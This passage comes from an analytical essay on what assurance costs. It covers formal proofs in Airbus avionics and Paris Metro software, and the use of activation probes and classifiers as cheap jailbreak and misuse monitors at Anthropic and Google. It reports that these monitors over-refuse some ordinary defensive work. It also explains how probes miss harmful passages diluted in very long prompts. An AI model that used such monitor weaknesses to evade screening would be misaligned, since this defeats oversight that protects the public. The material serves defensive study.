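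The proof tool needs approval too. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus had to define a set of representative cases and check that the tool gave the expected result on each. They expected some testing on real hardware to remain compulsory, because a new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software, and the software tests help to find faults in the computers.

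### What Airbus replaced

By 1999, Airbus's engineers required that proof be used "in replacement (not in addition)" of the most tedious and expensive testing, and they wanted a tool that ordinary developers could learn (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, 1999). Intel's engineers reached a similar conclusion about replacing testing with proof when they verified the Core i7.

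They chose to replace unit tests, which check one small function at a time. For each function, an engineer had to invent test cases, write and debug a test program, run it on special hardware and study the results. With Caveat, a proof tool from the French atomic energy commission, the engineer writes down what the function must do, runs the tool and studies the result.

Caveat works backwards from the required outcome to the condition that the inputs must meet. In `average_rating`, the final division has a result only if `count` isn't zero. In the patched program, that line runs only if `count` is above zero, so the tool has to prove

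count > 0 ⇒ count ≠ 0

which is always true. In the original program the left side was count ≥ 0, and the proof fails at zero.

Airbus began using Caveat in development in 2002. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, write that it was "quietly introduced", because it changed only the detailed design and the unit checks. Airbus later used such proofs on parts of the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report that the proofs took less effort overall than unit testing, even including the extra compiler checks, mostly because they made maintenance easier. Moy and Ledinot don't say how much less, and one of the article's authors worked at Airbus.

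The French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation gives a clearer figure. Its engineers had been checking by hand that abnormal inputs couldn't upset the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. This took about a person-month for every release. Setting up an automatic analysis also took about a person-month, after which the staff could rerun it with little effort. In person-months, and treating a rerun as free, the break-even number is

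N = 1 / (1 − 0) = 1

so Dassault gained nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. A substantial change to the algorithms could require some of the setup again. The calculation works out so well because one release of a flight-control program closely resembles the next, which gives a carry-over share close to one.

### No false alarms allowed

Caveat proves that a function meets its requirements. Astrée, a static analyser developed by French academics, proves that a whole program is free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. In November 2003 it did so for the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, which has 132,000 lines of C. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

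Astrée tracks the range of values that each variable could have, which can produce false alarms. Suppose a program divides by x·x + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. A crude analyser treats the two x's in x·x as if they could differ, so it calculates that x·x could be −1 and the divisor could be zero. The divisor is actually never below 1, but the analyser needs an extra rule about squares to exclude zero.

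Coverity's customers tolerated false positives in up to about 20 or 30 per cent of warnings. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, insisted on no false alarms, because a single unexplained alarm means the tool hasn't proved the program safe. Astrée's developers got close to this by tailoring the tool to one family of programs, which Airbus generates from engineering diagrams. This made it precise on those programs but less general.

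ENS describes Airbus as using Astrée, a tool for proving that a program has no run-time errors, on the A380's software by the end of 2004. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues still listed such proofs among the techniques Airbus was validating for future projects. The tools it had already given its development teams were Caveat and two analysers that calculate a program's maximum running time and memory use. Airbus had qualified all three, and had so far introduced only techniques that earned credit towards certification. Astrée's impressive result on real software evidently wasn't enough for Airbus to make it part of the certification process.

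### From a few proofs to a company rule

For years the benefits were limited. Airbus wrote most designs in informal language, so engineers spent a lot of time preparing them for the proof tools. Airbus then created its own formal design languages and software that turns a design into either a proof task or a test. It hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had no firm measurements but were confident of a 50 per cent gain on the first two projects.

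*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reports on three new products. About 60 developers had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5 per cent of them correct, leaving roughly 50 to be tested. Only 75 functions needed a person to help finish a proof. The authority had accepted the plans, the projects were on schedule, and Airbus now required the process for all new avionics software it wrote in-house.

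Each developer took a 12-day course. For 60 people that is 720 working days, or a little over three person-years, which costs about $800,000 at the $250,000 a year used for other companies. Airbus also had to develop the languages and tools, and the presentation gives neither that cost nor the amount saved. Airbus made the process compulsory, so it presumably thought the process was worthwhile, but outsiders can't check the calculation.

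Proofs of this kind can't show that the requirements are right. Moy and Ledinot note that errors in aircraft software already in service tend to come from the requirements, not the code. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Its design allowed this, so a proof that the code matched the design wouldn't have prevented either crash.

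### The driverless trains of line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, adopted formal methods because of concern about the safety of SACEM, a computer system to control trains on a busy suburban line. Work on SACEM began in 1977, and its code grew to more than 60,000 lines. Bonvoisin (2017) recounts in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* that the concern arose before the system carried passengers. Engineers then had to write a mathematical description of a program that already existed.

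Matra Transport, which supplied the software for line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, used mathematics from the start. It used the B method, in which engineers first write an abstract model of what the software must do. It might state that a train may enter a section of track only if no other train is there. They then refine the model in steps, for example by replacing "no other train is there" with a search through a table of occupied sections. At each step they must prove that the more detailed version never permits anything the previous one forbids. When the model is detailed enough, a tool translates it into a programming language.

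*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, gives the numbers for line 14. The model produced 86,000 lines of Ada code and required 27,800 proofs. Software completed nearly 92 per cent of the proofs, and people spent 7.1 person-months helping with the other 2,250 or so. At the usual rate, that work comes to about $148,000, or less than $2 per line of code, compared with about $575 per line for seL4. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the one for line 14 leaves out the work of writing and refining the model, which was probably much larger, and the proofs covered only the functions that affect safety.

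Matra's engineers reported that later tests found no errors in the proved software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reprints a 1998 remark by a manager at RATP, the customer, who called the software "almost perfect the first time". *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that nobody had noted a single malfunction since the line opened. CLEARSY, which sells the main tool for the B method, says the software still controls the line after its recent extension.

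Most of these accounts come from organisations that built the system or sell the method, although a serious failure on a busy metro line would have been hard to hide. The system also had protections besides the proofs, as the trains' computers used coded data to detect hardware faults and RATP ran its own validation of the software.

That validation was part of a longer process. According to a tutorial by RATP (2019), the supplier, RATP's own assessors, an independent assessor and a state authority all take part before a system enters service. RATP therefore had staff who could read a formal model and judge whether it described a safe railway.

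The European standard for this kind of railway software was EN 50128, which EN 50716 began to replace in 2023. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 has safety levels from 0 to 4. It recommends formal methods for specifying and designing software, and formal proof for checking it, at levels 1 and 2, and highly recommends both at levels 3 and 4. A supplier that leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain what it did instead and get the assessor's agreement. Many suppliers have met the standard without proofs, so the recommendation alone doesn't explain the use of proof on line 14. It probably mattered more that the customer had already been through the trouble with SACEM.

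### Security certificates and the paperwork problem

The Common Criteria, the security standard in the seL4 team's cost comparison, covers products such as operating systems and smart cards and has seven levels. At the lower levels, a laboratory examines the developer's documents, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. The top two levels also require formal mathematical work. At level 7, the developer must prove that the design matches the specification. The seL4 team proved that the code matches the specification, which level 7 does not require.

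Few products reach level 7, and those that do tend to be simple, such as data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Smart-card chips often reach level 5 or 6, because banks and governments insist on it. The standard was uncommon even among projects that used formal methods. It applied to only 6 per cent of the 54 such projects covered in *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009).

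Most buyers asked for less assurance. From 2002 the US government required evaluated products for its national-security systems, but vendors could usually meet the requirement at level 4 or below. Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 that year. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that the certificate showed Microsoft had done a lot of paperwork about its development process, but gave almost no information about the quality of the code. The evaluation also assumed that the system's users weren't hostile, which is unrealistic for a computer connected to the internet.

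Defenders reply that a certificate covers only what is in the document it refers to, and that buyers who want stronger protection can ask for it. Countries also recognise many of each other's certificates, so a vendor needn't repeat the evaluation in every market. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that evaluations had uncovered flaws in products and led vendors to improve how they worked, but it found that the programme had no good measure of its effectiveness.

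This is a fair defence of having evaluations, but it doesn't address the complaint about incentives. A vendor that needs a certificate to qualify for a contract has an incentive to choose the lowest level the buyer will accept, and to document its existing product instead of improving it.

### Why the rules had different effects

| | Aviation | Railways | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must provide | Evidence for each objective | Listed techniques or an agreed alternative | Evidence for the chosen level |
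| Whether a proof can replace other work | Yes, for some tests | Yes, if the assessor agrees | Mostly no, as each level adds to the one below |
| Who judges the evidence | Aviation authority | Operator, independent assessor and state | Laboratory paid by the vendor, under a national body |
| Whether an uncertified product can be sold | Not for use in flight | Not for use in service | Yes, to most buyers |

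What seems to have mattered most is whether companies could use proofs to replace existing work. If unit tests cost $100,000 and the equivalent proofs cost $60,000, a company that can drop the tests saves $40,000, while one that has to keep them spends an extra $60,000. Airbus started using proofs nine years before DO-333 appeared, so the supplement can't have caused its decision. It did need a certification authority to accept the proofs. DO-333 spares later companies much of the negotiation over whether their proofs will be accepted.

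Airbus could make its case because the authorities cared about objectives and would consider another way of meeting them. When a rule names a method, suppliers use it even where something cheaper would work as well. If a regulator ordered AI labs to build feature dictionaries, the labs would build them whether or not anyone could use them to correct a fault. But a rule that requires only a result lets suppliers keep relying on testing, and most have. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues wrote that most avionics projects still relied on informal designs and hand-written tests. Lecomte (2020), in *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, called industrial uses of formal methods exceptions to the general rule and mentioned a lack of explicit market demand as a common explanation.

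Flexible rules also depend on assessors who understand the alternatives. An official who can't tell whether a set of proved properties is complete has to either refuse the proofs or accept them on trust. Airbus's engineers could show the authorities that the properties they proved covered everything a function did, partly because each function was small. Nobody has an equivalent way to show that a feature dictionary covers everything a model does.

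Suppliers pay for assurance because they cannot sell uncertified products. That does not explain why they choose proofs, since aircraft makers met the requirement with tests for decades. Where a vendor can sell without a certificate, as with most security products, it can avoid paying for assurance altogether. A proof would then not replace any required expense, even if it cost less than testing.

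## Activation probes in production at Anthropic and Google

Airbus adopted proofs where they could replace unit tests it was already paying for. By 2025 Anthropic faced a similar expense. To screen conversations for requests that could help someone build a weapon, it had developed separate language models that added about a quarter to its computing costs. Within a year it had a much cheaper system in which a probe does most of the screening. Google has also put probes into Gemini, its main family of models. These are the clearest cases of AI labs adopting a tool that reads a model's internal computations.

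### The monitor that needed replacing

Users sometimes jailbreak a model, meaning they get it to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first dedicated defence, a pair of extra language models. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads the reply as the main model produces it. Anthropic trained both on conversations that other models wrote to fit a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow.

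According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair of classifiers blocked 95 per cent of the attacks that might otherwise have got past the main model's training. But they raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

### Why a probe costs so little to run

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation for itself. The main model has already processed the same text in order to reply, so its activations exist whether or not anybody uses them. A linear probe turns them into a score for each token t:

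p(t) = σ(w·h(t) + b)

This is the formula given earlier for detecting flattery, applied to one token at a time, and calculating it is the only extra work.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the saving for an open Google model. A probe that reads 4,096 activations at each of 46 layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so the number of operations per token is

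2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

A small separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The developer also needs a rule for turning many token scores into one decision. One option is a moving average, in which each new value is half the current score and half the previous value:

m(t) = 0.5 × p(t) + 0.5 × m(t−1)

The system then compares the highest value of m with a threshold. If a single token scores 1 and the tokens before it score 0, m reaches only 0.5. If three tokens in a row score 1, m reaches 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 therefore lets the system flag a suspicious phrase without flagging a single odd word.

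### Anthropic's 2025 study

In 2025, Anthropic first tested whether a detector that uses so little compute was accurate enough. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several kinds of probe, and separate classifiers of different sizes, on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half the prompts tried to obtain information about biological weapons and half were harmless. The researchers also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a detector, which reuses the computation of the earlier layers.

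The usual arrangement at the time was expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. The cheaper detectors compared as follows:

| Detector | Running cost, as a share of the main model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
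| Probe with a plain average over all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The compute figures for these three detectors are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. In their summary, Cunningham and colleagues say the better probes are comparable to a classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size and take almost no compute to run.

That is impressive for such a simple tool, but a classifier of that size is much weaker than the one Anthropic would have liked to replace. The result supports using a probe to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but not relying on the probe alone. When Cunningham and colleagues used a probe to select conversations for their most expensive classifier, the total cost fell by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

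### The cost of a two-stage system

In a two-stage system, the first detector checks everything and passes a fraction f of the traffic to the second. If the first costs c1 and the second c2, the total is

c = c1 + f × c2

As an illustration, suppose the probe costs 0.1 per cent of the main model's running cost, the second classifier costs 25 per cent, and the probe passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic. Then

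c = 0.1% + 0.055 × 25% ≈ 1.5%

compared with 25 per cent if the second classifier reads everything. The value of f comes from the production test described below, while the two costs come from the 2025 study, so the result isn't a measurement of any real system.

Almost all the remaining cost comes from the second stage. Even a free probe would lower the total only from 1.48 to 1.38 per cent, while a probe that sent 20 per cent of traffic to the second stage would raise it to 5.1 per cent. A lab that already has a probe therefore gains more by making it more accurate than by making it cheaper.

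### What the 40-fold reduction refers to

In January 2026 Anthropic published a production version of this design. A probe reads activations from every layer of the main model and checks every conversation. If its score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs:

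| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction is the drop from 150, the highest figure in the table, to 3.5. The 150 is for a design that Anthropic built because it was harder to fool than the first. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

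Much of the compute saving did not come from reading activations. The third system has no probe but cut compute by a factor of 5.4, partly because its classifiers came from newer and more efficient models. The probe accounts for the remaining factor of eight. The small first classifier used about 77 per cent of the third system's compute, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none reduces the total from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe also passed on 5.5 per cent of traffic, compared with about 10 per cent for the small classifier, which reduces the total to 3.5.

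On about 7,000 test conversations, the probe performed almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than the small classifier. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Combining two ordinary classifiers helped much less.

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the new system scored real conversations alongside the existing one without deciding what users saw. Anthropic says the rate is 87 per cent lower than the original classifiers' 0.38 per cent. Most of that improvement came before the probe, since the two intermediate systems refused even fewer queries. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, close to the illustrative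 1.5 per cent above.

The two stages also avoid the loss of trust that false positives caused among Coverity's customers. The probe flagged 5.5 per cent of traffic for a second model to check, and the complete system refused 0.05 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of flagged traffic went through. Anthropic's users never see the probe's false alarms, because the second model clears them with a small amount of extra computing. The lab can therefore make the probe very sensitive without annoying users.

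### Google's comparison on Gemini

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions for a different kind of misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is a hard test because a security engineer checking a company's own systems may ask nearly the same thing as an attacker.

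They compared the probes with three Gemini models given written instructions to classify the same prompts. Their main measure was a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms about ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

| Detector | Weighted error | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
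| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe with a plain average | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average. The probe with ten-token windows, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, performed nearly as well as the two larger Gemini models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. On short prompts it missed 8.6 per cent of attacks, the same share as Flash. In conversations with several turns, it missed 26 per cent, while Flash missed 14 per cent.

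Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The system allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Flash. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The difference in cost is too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in accuracy may be, because the margins of error overlap.

Kramár and colleagues say these findings guided the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They measured accuracy on test sets that they deliberately made different from the training data, but real traffic could differ in other ways.

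### Failures on long prompts

The plain average in the last row of the table missed 14 per cent of harmful short prompts but nearly all of the long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 10 before the conversion to a probability, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens the average is

(100 × 10 − 50) / 150 ≈ 6.3

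which clearly indicates harm. In a prompt of a million tokens the same passage gives

(100 × 10 − 999,900) / 1,000,000 ≈ −1.0

and the probe reports nothing unusual.

Using the highest single score instead causes the opposite problem, because the more harmless tokens a prompt contains, the more likely one of them is to score high by accident. One design based on the highest scores flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the probe with ten-token windows takes a weighted average of the scores within each window and uses the highest average. A harmful passage can still produce a high score however long the rest of the prompt is, and a single odd token has less effect.

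The alternative is to train on long prompts, which works, as the third row of the table shows, but made training 22 times as expensive. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations from one layer on a million-token prompt take about eight gigabytes at two bytes per number. A few thousand such prompts won't fit in the memory of the machines that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

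Kramár and colleagues avoided most of this expense by improving the design of the probe. They did some of the work by hand and some with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the best had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent after training only on short prompts. The search would have been far less practical if each trial had cost 22 times as much.

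### The fixed cost of a probe

A probe needs labelled examples, but Google's training set had only 3,175 prompts. Security experts selected and labelled the 1,928 short attack prompts in that set. At $100 each, the price Zhu and Kang assumed for an expert annotation, those labels would cost about $193,000. Four engineers working for a year would add $1 million at the rate used for other companies.

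On the illustrative figures above, a lab that spends $1 billion a year running its models would save about $235 million a year by using the two-stage system instead of a classifier that reads everything. At that rate, the lab would recover $1.2 million in two days. A company that spends $1 million a year would save $235,000 and need about five years. These estimates exclude the cost of the test data and the earlier research. Anthropic describes its probes as building on its interpretability research, and another company would have to repeat some of that work or learn from what Anthropic published.

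The lab has to train a new probe for every model, but training is quick and the lab can reuse the labelled conversations and software. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their available training conversations because more didn't help, and Google could train its probes on far fewer machines than it needs to run Gemini. Both groups trained their probes directly on activations, although other researchers have built detectors from sparse autoencoder features.

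### Later releases in 2026

Anthropic has since used the design to block requests in its most capable public models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described a probe that screens all traffic for signs of cyberattacks and a trained language model that examines whatever the probe flags. It uses both results to decide whether to block a conversation. Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic said its default cyber safeguards would resemble Fable 5's (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes a probe followed by a classifier.

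Anthropic had another reason to build these systems besides saving money. It said that new safeguards, including the cyber classifiers, allowed it to release Fable 5 for general use. It offered the same model without those safeguards, as Mythos 5, only to approved partners. The monitor was therefore a condition for selling the model widely, though Anthropic set that condition itself. A lab in that position will pay for some kind of monitor, and a probe makes the monitor cheap enough to run on every conversation.

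Users bear some of the burden. Anthropic prioritized catching misuse over avoiding false alarms to launch Fable 5 sooner. In July, it explained that it had set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, which meant blocking some requests it would have preferred to allow, including ordinary defensive work. In the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests, so a false alarm usually means a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5.

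Both companies' systems still have limited robustness to determined attackers, even though Anthropic's probe-based system had the lowest rate of serious failures of the four that Anthropic compared.

### Why fine-tuning continued

A probe flags requests but doesn't correct the model, so Anthropic still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic lists this training, classifiers, access controls and later review of conversations as separate layers of protection. Kramár and colleagues justify monitoring by arguing that current training methods don't make refusals reliable enough, which is a reason to add a monitor to a fine-tuned model.

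In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues also considered training the main model to do the monitoring itself, but they objected that this could affect its other behaviour, make later corrections harder and complicate an already complex training process. A probe avoids these problems because it doesn't change the main model's weights, so the lab can retrain the probe without retesting everything else the model does.

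Even the monitor depends on fine-tuning, because its second stage is a fine-tuned Haiku model. In the experiments that led to the production system, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on labels from a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, but labels from their synthetic data worked about as well.

Anthropic saved money by using a probe for most of the conversations that a language model would otherwise have read, but it still paid for fine-tuning. A feature dictionary would instead have to recover its cost by replacing fine-tuning fixes.

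## Feature dictionaries and steering

Google DeepMind has trained and published two large sets of feature dictionaries for its open Gemma models, so outsiders can estimate what such dictionaries cost. Dictionaries can detect and steer behaviour, but in most direct comparisons a cheaper method has worked at least as well. In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that a model's own neurons could be used for much of the same work without a dictionary.

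### From recorded activations to a steered model

To build the first set, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) ran text resembling Gemma's training data through Gemma 2 and recorded the activations at three places in each layer. They shuffled the recordings, scaled them to a standard size and trained separate autoencoders for each place.

Let x be the list of activations for one token, f the list of features and x̂ the rebuilt activations. The encoder and decoder calculate

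f = JumpReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The W and b terms are the autoencoder's weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.7 stays 0.7. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the squared error in the rebuilt list, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each one.

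Suppose the activations are (3, 4). One solution uses two features to rebuild them as (3, 3.8), with a squared error of 0.04. Another uses one feature to rebuild them as (2.8, 3.9), with a squared error of 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.24 and 0.15, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.042 and 0.051, so training favours two features. Nobody knows the best value of λ in advance, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several autoencoders for each place and released more than 2,000 in all.

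The features still need descriptions, which a language model usually writes. Researchers can check a description by testing whether a model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

To steer with a feature, an engineer takes its column of W_dec, written d, and adds it to the activations:

x′ = x + αmd

Here m is a typical high activation for the feature and α is the steering strength. This is the same operation as steering with any other vector. The dictionary provides many directions, but someone still has to pick the right one and tune α.

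### What Google's dictionaries cost

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 per cent of the computing that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so Google needed at least 6 × 10^22. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the work takes

6.3 × 10^22 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 44,000 hours

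At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is about $110,000. Google used its own chips, so its actual cost was probably different.

Storage could cost more than computing. The recorded activations filled about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 million gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for a month would cost $450,000.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the newer Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind announced that the project had involved storing 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

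| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Gemma 2: all layers of 2B and 9B, some of 27B | Gemma 3: all layers of five sizes, 270M to 27B |
| Weights in the autoencoders | Hundreds of billions | Over a trillion |
| Data stored | 20 pebibytes | 110 petabytes |
| One month's storage at the assumed price | $450,000 | $2.2 million |

A lab might be able to avoid most of the storage bill by regenerating activations when it needs them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, but at the prices assumed here, regenerating them is cheaper. Activations for eight billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, which costs $2,200 a month to store. Running the same text through the model again takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, or $250 of H100 time, and produces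 the activations for every layer at once. Google may pay far less for disks than a cloud customer does. Its researchers also wanted to be able to retrain any autoencoder at any time, which is easier with stored activations.

### The price for a frontier model

According to Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope took about 15 per cent as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. If a frontier model costs $500 million to train, the same share would be $75 million. If each fix saves $50,000, as assumed earlier, a lab would need 1,500 fixes to recover that. A leading lab could still afford it, since $75 million is about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

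The 15 per cent figure is probably much too high for a lab that wants a working tool and not a research collection. Training a language model and training an autoencoder both take about six operations per weight per token, so the autoencoders' share of the model's computing is

(autoencoder weights × autoencoder tokens) / (model weights × model tokens)

An autoencoder with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights, and one for each of the 42 layers makes 39.5 billion. Google trained autoencoders of this size on 8 billion tokens. It trained the model's 9.2 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens. In billions, the share is

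(39.5 × 8) / (9.2 × 8,000) ≈ 0.4%

Most of Gemma Scope's computing therefore went into extra places, sizes and values of λ. A single set for the $500 million model would cost 0.4 per cent of that, or about $2 million, which the lab could recover after 40 fixes.

But larger models may need many more features. Google trained its widest autoencoders with a million features per layer and 16 billion tokens. With the same settings, the share rises to about 7 per cent, or $34 million. OpenAI's autoencoder for the middle layer of GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The share falls for models trained on more text, unless their dictionaries also need more text.

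Tools that follow a computation from one layer to another cost even more. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features found in one layer help to reproduce the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A model with 26 layers therefore needs 351 decoders instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues used more efficient software to keep the number of operations roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grew with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

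Labeling features can cost more than training the autoencoders. The single set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B would have 5.5 million features. Labeling them at one cent each would cost $55,000, compared with about $3,300 for the computing. At the same price, labeling a model with 100 layers and a million features in each would cost $1 million. A lab could save money by labeling only the features that respond to the fault it is investigating.

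Eight engineers working for a year would add $2 million. The $5 million in the earlier break-even calculations is therefore reasonable for one fairly small set of dictionaries on a frontier model but too low for a set with a million features per layer.

### Comparisons with cheaper methods

AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is

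3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This formula punishes a method that forces the concept into the text but ruins the answer. Prompting did best on AxBench, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with dictionary features was well behind both.

Poor choice of features may explain part of that gap. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three small models. They measured how well a language model could describe each autoencoder's features, and used AxBench's score to measure how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.298. This means that for two autoencoders picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

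Wang and colleagues then chose features by a different method, strengthening one at a time and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the features with large effects improved the steering score by about 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, however, interpretability was no longer linked to steering, so a lab that pays for clearer descriptions shouldn't expect better control.

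Dictionaries have also worked less well than hoped as detectors. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors of harmful intent on prompts that differed from the training examples. They had hoped that a detector built on a few interpretable features would handle these prompts better than plain linear probes, but the probes did better and cost far less. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods also matched dictionaries at finding misleading correlations and detecting poor-quality data.

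One explanation is that an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so its features lack some of the information that a probe can use when it reads the activations directly. The missing information might include the concept that the lab cares about. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ from artificial ones, but a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a complete dictionary.

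### Google and Anthropic change direction

After these results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, who leads the team, told Sam Marks of Anthropic in an online exchange that the probe experiment was only one reason. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models had also gone badly, and the features had other defects, such as missing concepts. Nanda considered the few practical successes narrow or contrived, and thought good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if the tool were as powerful as people had hoped.

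The team also criticised its own research methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations with a limited number of features. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful, so the team learned little from better scores. It now recommends testing a method early on a task with a measurable result. It also recommends "method minimalism", or starting with methods such as prompting, steering or probes and adding complexity only when they fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering beat more complex methods.

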